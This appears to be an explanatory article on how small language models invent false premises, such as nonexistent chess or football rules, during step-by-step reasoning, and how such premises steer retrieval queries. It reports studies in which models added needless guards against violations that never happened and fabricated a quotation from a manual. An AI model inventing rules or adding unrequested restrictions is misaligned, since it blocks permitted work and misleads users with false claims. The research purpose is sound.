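# Hallucinated Premises in the Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of Small Language Models, and How Retrieved Text Can Correct Them

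## Small models, step-by-step reasoning and retrieval

A hallucinated premise is a false statement of fact that a language model introduces into its own reasoning and then relies on. For example, when asked whether a chess player may castle, a model may invent a rule that a king loses the right to castle after two checks. It may then search for that rule and answer "no" based on the real passages it retrieves about castling and checks. Although the rule doesn't exist, these passages make the answer look researched.

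Large models also make this error. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) reproduces a reply in which GLM-5.1 cites a "special rule" that its game does not define. The problem is more pressing for small models. They hold fewer facts, so developers tend to connect them to a search system, which is useful only if the model searches for the right thing.

### Small instruction-tuned models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine what comes next. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. A small instruction-tuned model has up to about 9 billion. Its developers first trained it only to continue text, then trained it further to follow instructions. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state from its weights, without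 looking anything up.

The further training usually has several stages. *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, from IBM Research, describes supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. Granite 4.2 comes in sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters. All three went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, coding, reasoning and tool calling (using outside software such as a search engine). Only the two larger models went on to a stage that included search-driven work, so the smallest may be less prepared to run its own searches.

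People run small models mainly because they can run them on their own machines. NVIDIA (2026) lists memory, latency, hardware compatibility, cost and privacy as the constraints that keep developers of device assistants, game characters and similar products from using large models. Its small model Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B, released in October 2026, needs as little as about 4 gigabytes of memory in its target uses. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, far more memory than a laptop has. Running a model locally also helps with privacy, because a clinic that keeps both the model and the document collection on its own computer does not have to send patient records to anyone.

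Renting a small model is also cheap. LLM Reference's *Best Small Language Models Under 10B Parameters (2026)* (2026), a ranking dated 13 November, puts Qwen3.5-9B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, first in its class and lists its price as $0.15 per million output tokens. (The "B" stands for billions of parameters.) Other current models on the list are the 8B and 3B versions of Granite 4.2 and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which NVIDIA used as the base for Bolt. Alibaba has begun to release a successor family, Qwen4. Its first smaller model, reported on 4 December by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 in *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026), has 35 billion parameters, too many to count as small here.

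Most experiments on small models and retrieval used models from 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than current ones. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, LLM Reference gives 44.25% for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, and 66.5% for Qwen3.5-2B, which has about a quarter of the parameters. Error rates from the older models may therefore be higher than those of current models, perhaps by a lot. But MMLU-Pro includes the right answer among the options, so a higher score doesn't show what a model writes when it lacks a fact and its context doesn't supply it.

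### Zero-shot chain of thought

A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Researchers first elicited it by including several solved problems in the prompt, with the steps written out, for the model to imitate. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced these examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step." Reasoning elicited by an instruction alone, without worked examples, is called zero-shot chain of thought.

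Their method uses two prompts. The first contains the question and the trigger sentence, and the model continues with its reasoning. The second contains the question, the trigger sentence and that reasoning, followed by a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes. The model therefore answers with its own earlier text as input alongside the user's question, and nothing in the prompt separates facts the user supplied from facts the model made up.

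The gains were large in arithmetic. With text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Accuracy was higher with eight worked examples, at 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

Kojima and colleagues found no such gain on commonsense questions. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on StrategyQA, where the model has to work out for itself which intermediate facts a question depends on, rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but most of that rise came from the wording of the prompt that extracted the answer. When that prompt was simply "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without step-by-step reasoning and 52.3% with it.

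One plausible reading is that an arithmetic word problem contains nearly every fact needed to solve it, whereas a commonsense question leaves the model to supply some of them. Writing out steps helps the model arrange facts but cannot add ones it lacks. Kojima and colleagues viewed the same results more favourably. They found that many of the commonsense chains were logically correct, or contained only mistakes a human could understand, and suspected that the reasoning had improved in ways the score did not measure. The two readings are compatible, since a chain can be logically correct and still start from a false premise.

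Users can still get basic chain-of-thought output from a language model by asking for a step-by-step answer, as VentureBeat noted in its coverage of an earlier Granite release. Many current small models do this without being asked because their developers trained them to reason before answering. According to IBM's documentation, *Granite 4.2*, the models in that family write their reasoning between special markers by default, and a developer can switch it off or choose a brief "low-effort" version. Qwen describes step-by-step thinking as the default for Qwen3.5-9B, but for the 2B model it is off unless users turn it on. Someone who swaps the 9B model for the 2B one to save memory, without changing the settings, therefore gets a smaller model that also writes no reasoning.

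There are good reasons to limit a model's reasoning, especially on one's own hardware. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the programmer Willison (2026) reports waiting 21 minutes for a single drawing while the model produced 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of output. That model is three times the size of a small one, and its default effort setting was the highest. NVIDIA lets developers cap Bolt's thinking to meet a time limit. Less reasoning gives a model fewer sentences in which to state an invented fact, but it also leaves less text to check, and a model can rely on a false belief without writing it down.

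### The parts of a retrieval pipeline

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching passages from a collection and placing them in the prompt before the model answers. In the simplest systems, the search query is the user's question, word for word, and the model has no influence on what the system looks up. In others, the model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes its own queries. Its search plan is the ordered list of these sub-questions and queries.

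An example in IBM's documentation shows how reasoning feeds into such a request. When a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model first writes that a weather function exists, that it takes a city, and that the city should be Boston. It then issues the call. The user supplied the city in this case, but a rule the model invented while reasoning would enter the query in the same way.

The query goes to a retriever, a program that ranks the passages in the collection. Developers prepare these passages in advance by cutting documents into pieces, often of a few hundred words. Keyword search ranks them by the words they share with the query. Its standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words than to common ones, gives less and less extra credit each time a word recurs, and marks down long passages, which match more words by chance. Embedding search works on meaning. A separate neural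 network turns every passage, and then the query, into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The retriever then ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos θ = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q is the query's vector and d the passage's. A value near 1 indicates similar content. Keyword search tends to miss paraphrases, and embedding search tends to blur exact names and numbers, so many systems combine them.

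Both methods rank passages by their resemblance to the query, which is a poor guide to whether a rule exists. A query such as "castling forbidden after two checks" shares words and meaning with every genuine passage on castling and check, so those passages rank near the top. Discarding results below a minimum score doesn't remove them, because the invented rule is similar enough to the real ones that they score high.

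Whether retrieved passages can correct a false premise depends on the collection they come from. A silent corpus is a collection that neither supports nor contradicts the premise. A set of guides to chess openings would probably be silent on the two-check rule. The official laws of chess contradict the rule indirectly, because they list the circumstances in which a player loses the right to castle, and two checks are not on the list. Rulebooks seldom contain explicit denials of rules that nobody has proposed, so a human or machine reader often has to notice that a rule is missing.

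The system then assembles a prompt from the passages, the question and usually an instruction to answer from the passages. The prompt has to fit in the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. This limit is rarely a problem now, since Bolt accepts about 64,000 tokens and Granite 4.2 about 128,000. Using the text is harder than fitting it in, and NVIDIA says that one of the things a small conversational model has to do well is stick to the relevant parts of a context that also contains distracting material.

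Last, the model generates an answer. Researchers often score it by exact match, the share of answers that are identical to the reference answer once case, articles and punctuation are ignored. "The Eiffel Tower." matches "eiffel tower", but "the tower in Paris" does not. Exact match ignores the reasoning, so a model that reaches "no" through an invented rule gets full credit whenever "no" is correct. To find out whether a wrong answer comes from the search or from the model, experimenters use oracle retrieval, which skips the retriever and gives the model a passage chosen because it contains the answer.

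### False premises, invalid inferences and slips in arithmetic

A premise is a statement of fact that later reasoning steps rely on. A chain of thought can go wrong in its premises or elsewhere, and looking things up corrects only some of these errors. Suppose White's king has been in check twice, White blocked both checks with other pieces, and neither the king nor the rook has moved. May White castle?

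- **A false premise.** "A king that has been in check twice may not castle. White's king has been in check twice. So White may not castle." The conclusion follows, but the opening statement is untrue. A passage with the actual rule can correct it.
- **An invalid inference from true premises.** "A player may not castle while in check. White is not in check now. So White may castle." Both statements are true and the conclusion does not follow, because an enemy piece may be attacking a square that the king must cross, which also forbids castling. Looking up each statement would only confirm it.
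- **A slip in arithmetic.** "The clock gives 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, so White has 120 minutes for 40 moves." Forty times 30 seconds is 20 minutes, and the total is 110. A calculator fixes this and a library does not.

Whether an error counts as a bad premise or a bad inference can depend on which premises the model writes down. If the model had also written "check is the only thing that prevents castling", its inference would have been valid but based on a false premise, which a rulebook could have corrected. A program that checks only the sentences a model writes will miss the premises the model leaves out.

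### Fabricated premises and false-premise questions

A fabricated premise, or hallucinated premise, is a false premise that the model introduces and that appears in neither the question nor any source. In a false-premise question, the user's wording contains the false statement, as in "Why did the chess federation ban castling after two checks?" The two are easy to confuse because the model may make the same false claim about castling in both cases.

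False premises in a question and false premises introduced during reasoning call for different remedies because they enter at different times. Before the model generates anything, a system can extract what a question assumes, look it up, and warn the model or the user. This does not help with "May White castle?", because the question is sound and the error appears only during the reasoning, possibly after the system has finished its only search. Training a model to challenge its users may not help much either, because the user has made no claim to challenge. Conversely, a program that checks the model's reasoning sentence by sentence can miss a false assumption in the question if the model accepts it without restating it.

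For the same reason, a good score on false-premise questions is weak evidence about fabricated premises. Planting a false statement in the model's reasoning is a closer test, and it lets researchers choose which statement is false. But a model may treat a planted statement differently from one it would have produced unprompted.

In a pipeline with several steps, a hallucinated premise can turn into a false-premise question that no person asked. A model that has invented the two-check rule may write the sub-question "When did the two-check castling rule come into force?" and pass it to a second model, or to a fresh prompt that contains none of the earlier reasoning. Methods for false-premise questions do apply to this sub-question, provided that the system checks the model's own sub-questions as carefully as it would check users' questions.

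## Why a model invents a rule

*Phantom Guardrails* (July 2026) is the closest controlled experiment on invented rules. The researchers asked models to fix failures in a simple board game, sometimes when nothing had failed, and used ordinary code to check whether the failures the models cited were real.

### A guard against a move nobody made

In each run, a model receives the records of twelve games played on a 16-square board. Each game has four moves, and each move is tagged as legal or illegal. The model then picks from a menu of four "guards", small pieces of software that run alongside a game-playing program. One guard repairs garbled moves, one adds notes to the program's view of the board, one blocks moves that leave the board, and one blocks a "special-rule violation". The model may also pick nothing, and it gives a one-sentence reason for its choice.

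The special-rule guard blocks only illegal castling. But the program that generates the games cannot produce a castling move, so the guard has nothing to block unless the researchers insert one by hand. After each run, code searches the records for the violation, so no second model has to judge whether the first one was right.

The researchers ran five models twelve times each on every set of games. All 60 runs picked the special-rule guard when the records contained an illegal castling move, and none did when every move was legal and the games had no noticeable pattern. In another set, every move was legal, but a square happened to repeat in three to five of the twelve games. On that set, 15 of the 60 runs picked the guard and cited a violation that had not happened. GLM-5.1 appealed to a rule "that a cell cannot be played twice", and DeepSeek V4 Pro suggested "no immediate repetition",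 but the game has neither rule.

GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 invented violations, in 12 attempts. Qwen3.7-Max invented a violation three times, DeepSeek V4 Pro once, and the other two models never. Three models that the researchers added later produced two more cases in 36 runs. The overall rate of 25% describes most of these models poorly, so anyone choosing a model for a pipeline would have to test that particular model.

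The reply format also puts the guard before the reason, so some of these rules may be justifications for a choice the model had already made rather than premises that led to it.

### When the models invented the rule

Three conditions had to coincide before a model invented a violation in a single request, and the researchers removed each in turn.

A model may invent a rule when it sees a pattern that resembles a familiar one. Many board games forbid moving to an occupied square, and chess has a rule about repeated positions. When the researchers planted a repeated square in four of the twelve games, the models invented a violation in 13 of 60 runs. The researchers then planted three patterns that match no well-known rule, in which moves shared a column, followed a fixed diagonal or landed on the corners. The models invented no violations in those 180 runs. They picked the harmless note-adding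 guard at similar rates for all four patterns, so they had probably noticed the other three too but had no rule to attach to them.

A model may invent a rule when the prompt leaves open whether other rules exist, as the original game prompt did. After the researchers added a note about the legality tags that ended "There are no hidden or additional rules beyond what the tags already check," fabrication fell from 15 of 60 runs to 0 of 60.

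**The original instruction presupposed failures.** It called the games "failing games" and asked the model for guards to remove the failures. A neutral version called them "logged games" and asked for whatever guards the records warranted. This change alone also reduced fabrication to 0 of 60. GLM-5.1 still remarked on the repeated squares, but now treated them as poor strategy.

Zero in 60 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The menu's wording may also be a fourth condition. It offered a guard against a "special-rule violation", which gave the models a ready place to put an invented rule. That phrase was not enough by itself, since it also appeared in the 180 runs where the models invented no rules. But the researchers never tested legal games with a repeated square and a menu without the phrase, so it may have been necessary.

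The neutral instruction also stopped working once the models acted repeatedly. In a second setup, a model could add guards over four rounds but never remove them. The instruction did not mention failures, and every prompt reported that all twelve games were free of them. Even so, by the fourth round the models had added the castling guard in 11 of 60 sequences. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had never invented a violation when given only a single request, did so in 5 of 12 sequences. A search agent that adds findings to its notes and never deletes any is in a somewhat similar position.

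I would not put much weight on looser demonstrations of this effect.

 

According to the researchers' own records, an earlier version of the experiment, about defences against malicious instructions, seemed to show models adding needless protection in 59 of 60 runs, but the supposedly harmless text contained real attack strings. After the researchers corrected that and another flaw, models added needless protection in 12 of 60 runs when the harmless text had security-related words and in 9 of 60 when comparable text did not, a difference that chance could easily produce.

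The board-game result is cleaner, but it comes mostly from large models proposing software guards. Applying it to small models that answer questions is an inference, though a reasonable one, because the same conditions are easy to find in such questions. Two checks in a chess position resemble things that real rules cover, since a player may not castle while in check and in one chess variant the third check wins the game. The prompt seldom lists every rule, and a sub-question such as "Which rule prevents White from castling?" presupposes that such a rule exists.

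### Missing facts

These conditions describe when a model reaches for a rule. They don't explain why it lacks the right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, approached that question mathematically, by comparing two tasks: writing a true statement, and recognising whether a given statement is true. A model that often fails at recognition must also often write falsehoods. For a model fresh from its first stage of training, they proved that

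error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is measured on a test that is half valid statements and half random errors. V is the set of valid responses and E is the set of plausible wrong ones, so the second term is small when there are many plausible wrong responses. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of its training text, and ordinary training keeps it small.

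Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. For such facts, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. The full bound subtracts three terms from that share: 2/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question; (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples; and δ. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates for each birthday and 20% of the examples appearing once, this gives 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%, less δ.

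An obscure tournament by-law is a rare, arbitrary fact, like a stranger's birthday, while the basic castling rule is repeated on countless pages. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise distinguishes spelling errors, which disappear as models grow, from errors about rare, arbitrary facts, which do not.

A small model may also be too limited to separate true statements from false ones, even when its training data would allow it, and the same mathematics then implies more errors. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a 1980s-style model that predicts each word from only the previous two. The theory suggests that small models will invent more, but it doesn't predict how much more.

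In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which sentences of a model's reasoning contained a false fact. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the share was 42% for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Qwen3-8B and 27% for Qwen3-14B. On questions about stories that the researchers had taught the models during the experiment, it was 50%, 51% and 44%, respectively. The share fell more steeply with model size on general knowledge, as one would expect if larger models had retained more from their original training.

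Models also make errors when they have the facts they need. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports tests of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions, along with separate questions about the facts each answer required. Many errors remained even when the model answered the separate questions correctly, so it had the facts but failed to apply them. GPT-Neo, a much smaller and older model with 2.7 billion parameters, could also invent facts when the question contained everything it needed. Kojima and colleagues gave it a problem about packing the cupcakes left after a brother had eaten 32 of 68. Told to think step by step, it wrote that the baker had put 32 cupcakes in a box and the box in the freezer.

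Kojima and colleagues also sorted faulty chains from a large model by hand. Among 50 wrong answers to commonsense questions, they attributed 62% to poor common sense, 28% to logic and none to factual mistakes. Among 50 wrong answers to arithmetic problems, 2% involved factual mistakes. These figures are weak evidence that false premises are rare, because neither set of questions asks for specialist knowledge and the categories overlap. For example, one of the commonsense chains rules out "reading" as an explanation for someone's moving eyes because readers supposedly look at the book and don't move their eyes around. That premise is false, whichever category the chain was put in.

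### Rewards for guessing

A model that lacks a fact could write "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this by choosing and tuning models on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, including MMLU-Pro, which LLM Reference uses to compare small models. Access to a search engine doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score when the search fails.

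The incentive changes if wrong answers lose points. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

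The argument about incentives is convincing, but it does not measure how much invention those incentives cause. In a talk with the same title as the paper he co-wrote, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". A stronger test would be to train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare them. The theory also concerns final answers, not premises in the middle of a chain, which get no score of their own.

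A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how scoring can favour the less reliable model. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. By accuracy alone, o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

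Small models may be especially unlikely to signal doubt. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes how 17 models responded to requests for programming features that cannot or do not exist. When two older models with 7 billion parameters, CodeLlama and CodeGemma, went along with a request, they expressed reservations only 4% of the time. But a much larger model, gpt-oss 120B, supported one impossible request with an invented quotation from an Intel manual.

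### Imitating a larger model

Developers often train small models on responses written by larger ones. A large model that knows the laws of chess may write "Under the rule on castling, White may not..." and complete the sentence correctly. A small model trained on many such responses could learn to cite rules without learning the rules themselves. In an unfamiliar case, it would cite a rule and invent plausible content for it.

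The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which training on facts new to the model at first reduced hallucination and later increased it. This fits the explanation, since a larger model's responses will contain facts new to the smaller one, but the study concerns new facts in general, not the imitation of style. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that training a reasoning model only on example responses or only with reinforcement learning tends to increase hallucination, while a full sequence of both can reduce it. Neither result separates the effect of a larger model's style from the effect of its facts, so imitation is the least well supported of the causes discussed here.

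### Falsehoods that training reinforces

By contrast, Atmakuru and Goyal tested their explanation directly on small models. They trained six models, four of which have 8 billion parameters or fewer, with reinforcement learning that rewarded any attempt ending in a correct answer, without checking the reasoning. A chain of thought could therefore contain the false claim that Mount Everest is in Arizona and still earn the full reward by ending with the correct answer that Everest is the highest mountain. Training would then reinforce the false claim along with the rest of the chain.

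To test whether the model retained such claims, the researchers extracted false statements from rewarded attempts and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement and three other wrong answers as options. After the training step, the model picked its own falsehood more often than before, by 4.83 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.17 points for falsehoods it had produced on questions outside the training set. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time, showed the largest increases.

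Models that wrote a falsehood and then corrected it retained it about as strongly as one they had left uncorrected, with gaps of at most 0.18 points. When the researchers replaced one option with "None of the above", which was now the correct choice, the models picked it 7.23 points less often after the training step than before.

The effect was strongest on hard questions, probably because the training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same question, so a rare success counts for more. The standard formula gives a correct attempt a weight of about 2.6 if it is the only correct one in eight, but about 0.4 if seven are correct. GRPO therefore most strongly reinforces falsehoods in lucky answers to hard questions, where the model's knowledge is weakest.

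This is good evidence that training reinforces particular falsehoods, but the model must already have invented them. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that picking a statement from a list differs from writing it unprompted. But they also found that the models assigned the falsehoods a higher probability as free text after training, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary use.

Step-by-step reasoning does not necessarily make models less factual overall. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) lists several studies in which long reasoning introduced unsupported claims or amplified early mistakes. But *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison under matched conditions in which a specific change both improved reasoning and made a model less factual.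 Length alone doesn't explain hallucination either. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026), the most faithful of the released models fabricated about one claim in seven, and a version trained with checks on its reasoning reduced this to 4.3% without writing less.

### Wording the prompt

A developer who uses someone else's model can change its prompt but not its training. The conditions in *Phantom Guardrails* suggest several prompt changes. The researchers tested some of them, though not on small models answering questions, so the developer needs to test each one on the model in use.

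The simplest change is to remove any suggestion that a rule must exist. For example, "Which rule prevents White from castling?" becomes "Do the passages contain a rule that prevents White from castling?" This matches the neutral instruction, which eliminated fabrication in single requests. Adding "or say that there is none" may not be enough. The original prompt already included the option to pick no guards, but the models still invented a violation in a quarter of the runs.

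Another option is to state that the rules in the prompt are complete, which also worked in the experiment. This is safe only when the statement is true. A retriever usually returns fragments of a rulebook, and if the prompt describes them as complete, the model may reject a real rule that the retriever missed. A developer could instead include the whole section on castling and describe only that section as complete, but the experiment did not test this.

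Removing the suggestive pattern is harder, because it is often part of the user's question. Deleting "the king has been in check twice" would prevent one invented rule, but a program cannot reliably identify irrelevant details without the rules. A warning such as "do not assume rules from similar games" would leave the question unchanged, but the researchers did not test one.

For systems that work in several rounds, they tested a stricter requirement in which the model had to name a game where the failure occurred, and code rejected any guard whose citation it could not confirm. The castling guard got through in none of 60 sequences, while the guards against real failures got through in all 60. A retrieval pipeline could similarly require a supporting passage for every rule. Checking that a passage supports a rule is much harder than looking up a tag in a game record, so the same success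 rate is unlikely.

The opening words of the reasoning also affect the answer. When Kojima and colleagues replaced "Let's think step by step" with "By using the fact that the earth is round," accuracy on MultiArith fell to 9.3%, about half of what the model scored with no trigger at all. In one case the model completed the sentence with "we can see that the candy would last her 8 days." They measured accuracy, not how often the model invented rules, but the example is a good reason not to begin a model's reasoning with a fact that may be irrelevant to the problem.

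Finally, a prompt can state the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues tested this on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in a 2026 paper. All four abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose, but they were still overconfident. At the two strictest settings, each would have scored higher by never answering. A developer could apply the same idea to premises with an instruction such as "State a rule only if you are at least 90% sure of it; otherwise write 'unknown' and search for it." This instruction is untested, and it depends on a small model judging its own confidence better than these much larger models did.

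## How an invented rule shapes the search plan

When a model writes its own queries, an invented rule can shape the search in four steps:

1. The model states the rule as a fact.
2. It splits the question into sub-questions that presuppose the rule.
3. It turns the sub-questions into queries.
4. The retriever returns the passages that most resemble the queries.

None of these steps tests whether the rule exists.

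### An invented offside rule

Here is a constructed example from football, not a model's output. Roughly, a player in the opponents' half is in an offside position when closer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. Playing the ball from there is usually an offence. A user asks, "A striker in an offside position receives the ball directly from a throw-in and scores. Does the goal stand?"

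The model begins: "Offside applies to throw-ins in the attacking half, with some exceptions." It then plans three sub-questions:

- What are the exceptions to offside for throw-ins in the attacking half?
- Does any exception cover this striker?
- How does play restart if none does?

All three presuppose that the rule exists, and so do the queries based on them. "Restart after offside from attacking-half throw-in" would probably retrieve the real provision that the referee awards an indirect free kick for offside. "Attacking-half throw-in offside exceptions" could retrieve the definition of an offside position, which mentions the opponents' half and so seems to support the invented rule. The model could conclude from these two accurate passages that the referee should disallow the goal and award a free kick.

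In fact the goal stands, unless someone committed a different offence. The International Football Association Board (IFAB) sets the rules of football. Under Law 11 of its *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026), in force since 1 July 2026, a player who receives the ball directly from a goal kick, a throw-in or a corner kick is exempt from offside in both halves of the pitch. The exemption ends once a team-mate touches the ball, because the striker no longer receives it directly from the throw.

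A search on the user's question has a good chance of finding this clause, since both contain the words "receives the ball directly from" and "throw-in". It could also find the sentence in Law 15 that prohibits scoring directly from a throw-in. That sentence is about a ball thrown straight into the goal, but a careless reader might apply it to the striker. Searching for the user's question avoids the invented rule but does not guarantee a correct answer.

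The model's own queries might also find the exemption, because they mention both offside and throw-ins, but this depends largely on how the developer has split the document into passages. *Laws of the Game & FA Rules*, the English Football Association's web version, puts the exemption just below several situations in which the referee should penalise a player. If a passage ended between these offences and the exemption, a search could return only the offences.

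### A rule on which the Laws are silent

Now suppose an opponent heads the throw-in straight back out, the same player takes the next one, and the striker scores from it. The model invents a different rule: "No player may take two throw-ins in a row." Its search plan is to look up what counts as "in a row" and what the penalty is.

The Laws contain no such rule, but several of their rules resemble it. Under Law 15, the thrower may not touch the ball again until another player has touched it. Under Law 10, every eligible player in a penalty shoot-out must take a kick before anyone takes a second. A query such as "same player takes consecutive throw-ins penalty" resembles both. A general clause in Law 15 also gives the throw-in to the other team for "any other offence", so a model that has invented the rule could also find a penalty for breaking it.

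No passage contradicts the invented rule. Law 15 sets out how the thrower must stand and throw, and doesn't mention who took the previous throw-in. A model would need the whole of Law 15, not just the two similar rules, to reasonably conclude that the invented rule doesn't exist. Even the complete Laws leave a little doubt, because IFAB acknowledges that they can't cover every situation and asks referees to settle the rest in the spirit of the game.

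The invented offside rule is therefore easier to correct. A single sentence in Law 11 refutes it, while finding evidence against the rule on consecutive throw-ins requires the full text of Law 15.

### Why a false first step reaches every later query

A language model generates each step of its reasoning from the question and all the steps before it. If x is the question and s₁ to sₙ are the steps, the probability of the whole chain is

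p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × p(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In the offside example, s₁ is the invented rule, s₂ to s₄ are the three sub-questions and s₅ to s₇ are their queries. The rule appears to the right of the bar in all six later factors, so it can influence every sub-question and every query. A false statement at s₄ could influence only the three queries.

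This model plans all its searches before it reads any retrieved passages, so the formula does not include them. Methods such as IRCoT, which search between reasoning steps, add passages to the right of the bar, where the invented rule also remains.

The formula shows where an early error can have an effect, but not how large the effect is. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that errors placed early in a chain carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors placed late. In the remaining cases, the model corrected the error or reached its answer without relying on it. Task difficulty mattered more than the error's position. Among chains with three or four steps left, early errors were no more harmful than late ones.

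Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They took a model's own correct solution to a competition mathematics problem, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new chain. In one version they also changed the answer, wherever it still appeared, by 1 or 10. This change reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

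That planted step was probably unusually persuasive because it looked like a nearly finished solution. On a separate benchmark of faulty first steps, Liao and colleagues found that the accuracy of eight models fell by at most 11.4%. They also had models write 64 possible first steps, used a second model to score them, and continued only the best 16. This reduced computation by up to 70% without reducing accuracy. The scoring model specialised in mathematics, so a developer would need a different one to recognise an invented offside rule.

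### Searching for support

These experiments involved no searching. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models a search tool and up to eight actions to answer a question about a fictional world. In some runs, the user's message suggested a wrong answer. Xiao and Yu recorded whether the model's searches returned any document that supported the right answer.

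For GPT-5.6 Luna, the wrong suggestion reduced the share of runs that found a document with evidence against it by 55.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 43.5 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two measures fell by 41 and 42 points respectively. These two models mostly failed to find this evidence, as one would expect if the suggestion had shaped their queries. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 found it about as often as before, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 22 points. Three larger Claude models lost no accuracy.

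All ten models are probably much more capable than a small model, and the false statement came from the user, so the result may not apply to rules that a small model invents. The collections were also tiny, with 19 to 29 documents of about 17 words each. A model that misses the contrary evidence among 29 documents could easily miss it in a real rulebook.

Psychologists have known about a similar pattern in people since the 1960s. In Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, participants try to find the rule behind those three numbers by proposing other sequences. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and propose 8-10-12, which fits both their guess and the actual rule, any increasing numbers. They would learn more from 1-2-3, which fits the rule but not their guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) applies this idea to language models, separating bias in how a model reads evidence from bias in which evidence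 it looks for. Searching for exceptions to an invented offside rule is like proposing 8-10-12, and it would be more useful to search for whether offside applies to throw-ins at all.

A developer can look for this pattern in a system's logs. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) describes a prompt that asks a language model whether a search agent spent half or more of its actions on the same wrong answer. The prompt includes the correct answer, so it works only on test questions with known answers. It also does not show why the agent got stuck. The cause may be poor planning rather than an invented fact.

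### The case for guessing first

Sengupta and Wang (2026) argue in *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?* that a wrong guess can help, because small models are poor at breaking questions into parts and their first guesses, even when wrong, are often close to the truth. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason step by step about which major Assassin's Creed video game is set in London, it proposed listing every game in the series and researching each one. When they asked for a direct answer, it named *Unity*. That game is set in Paris, but information about it leads to its successor, *Syndicate*, which is set in London.

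The method has four stages. First, the model answers the question without reasoning. It then explains its answer as a series of short statements, each with a subject, a relationship and an object, such as "Modrić, plays for, AC Milan". The system searches for each statement and retrieves the five closest passages. Finally, the model receives the question, its first answer, the statements and the passages, with an instruction to look for flaws.

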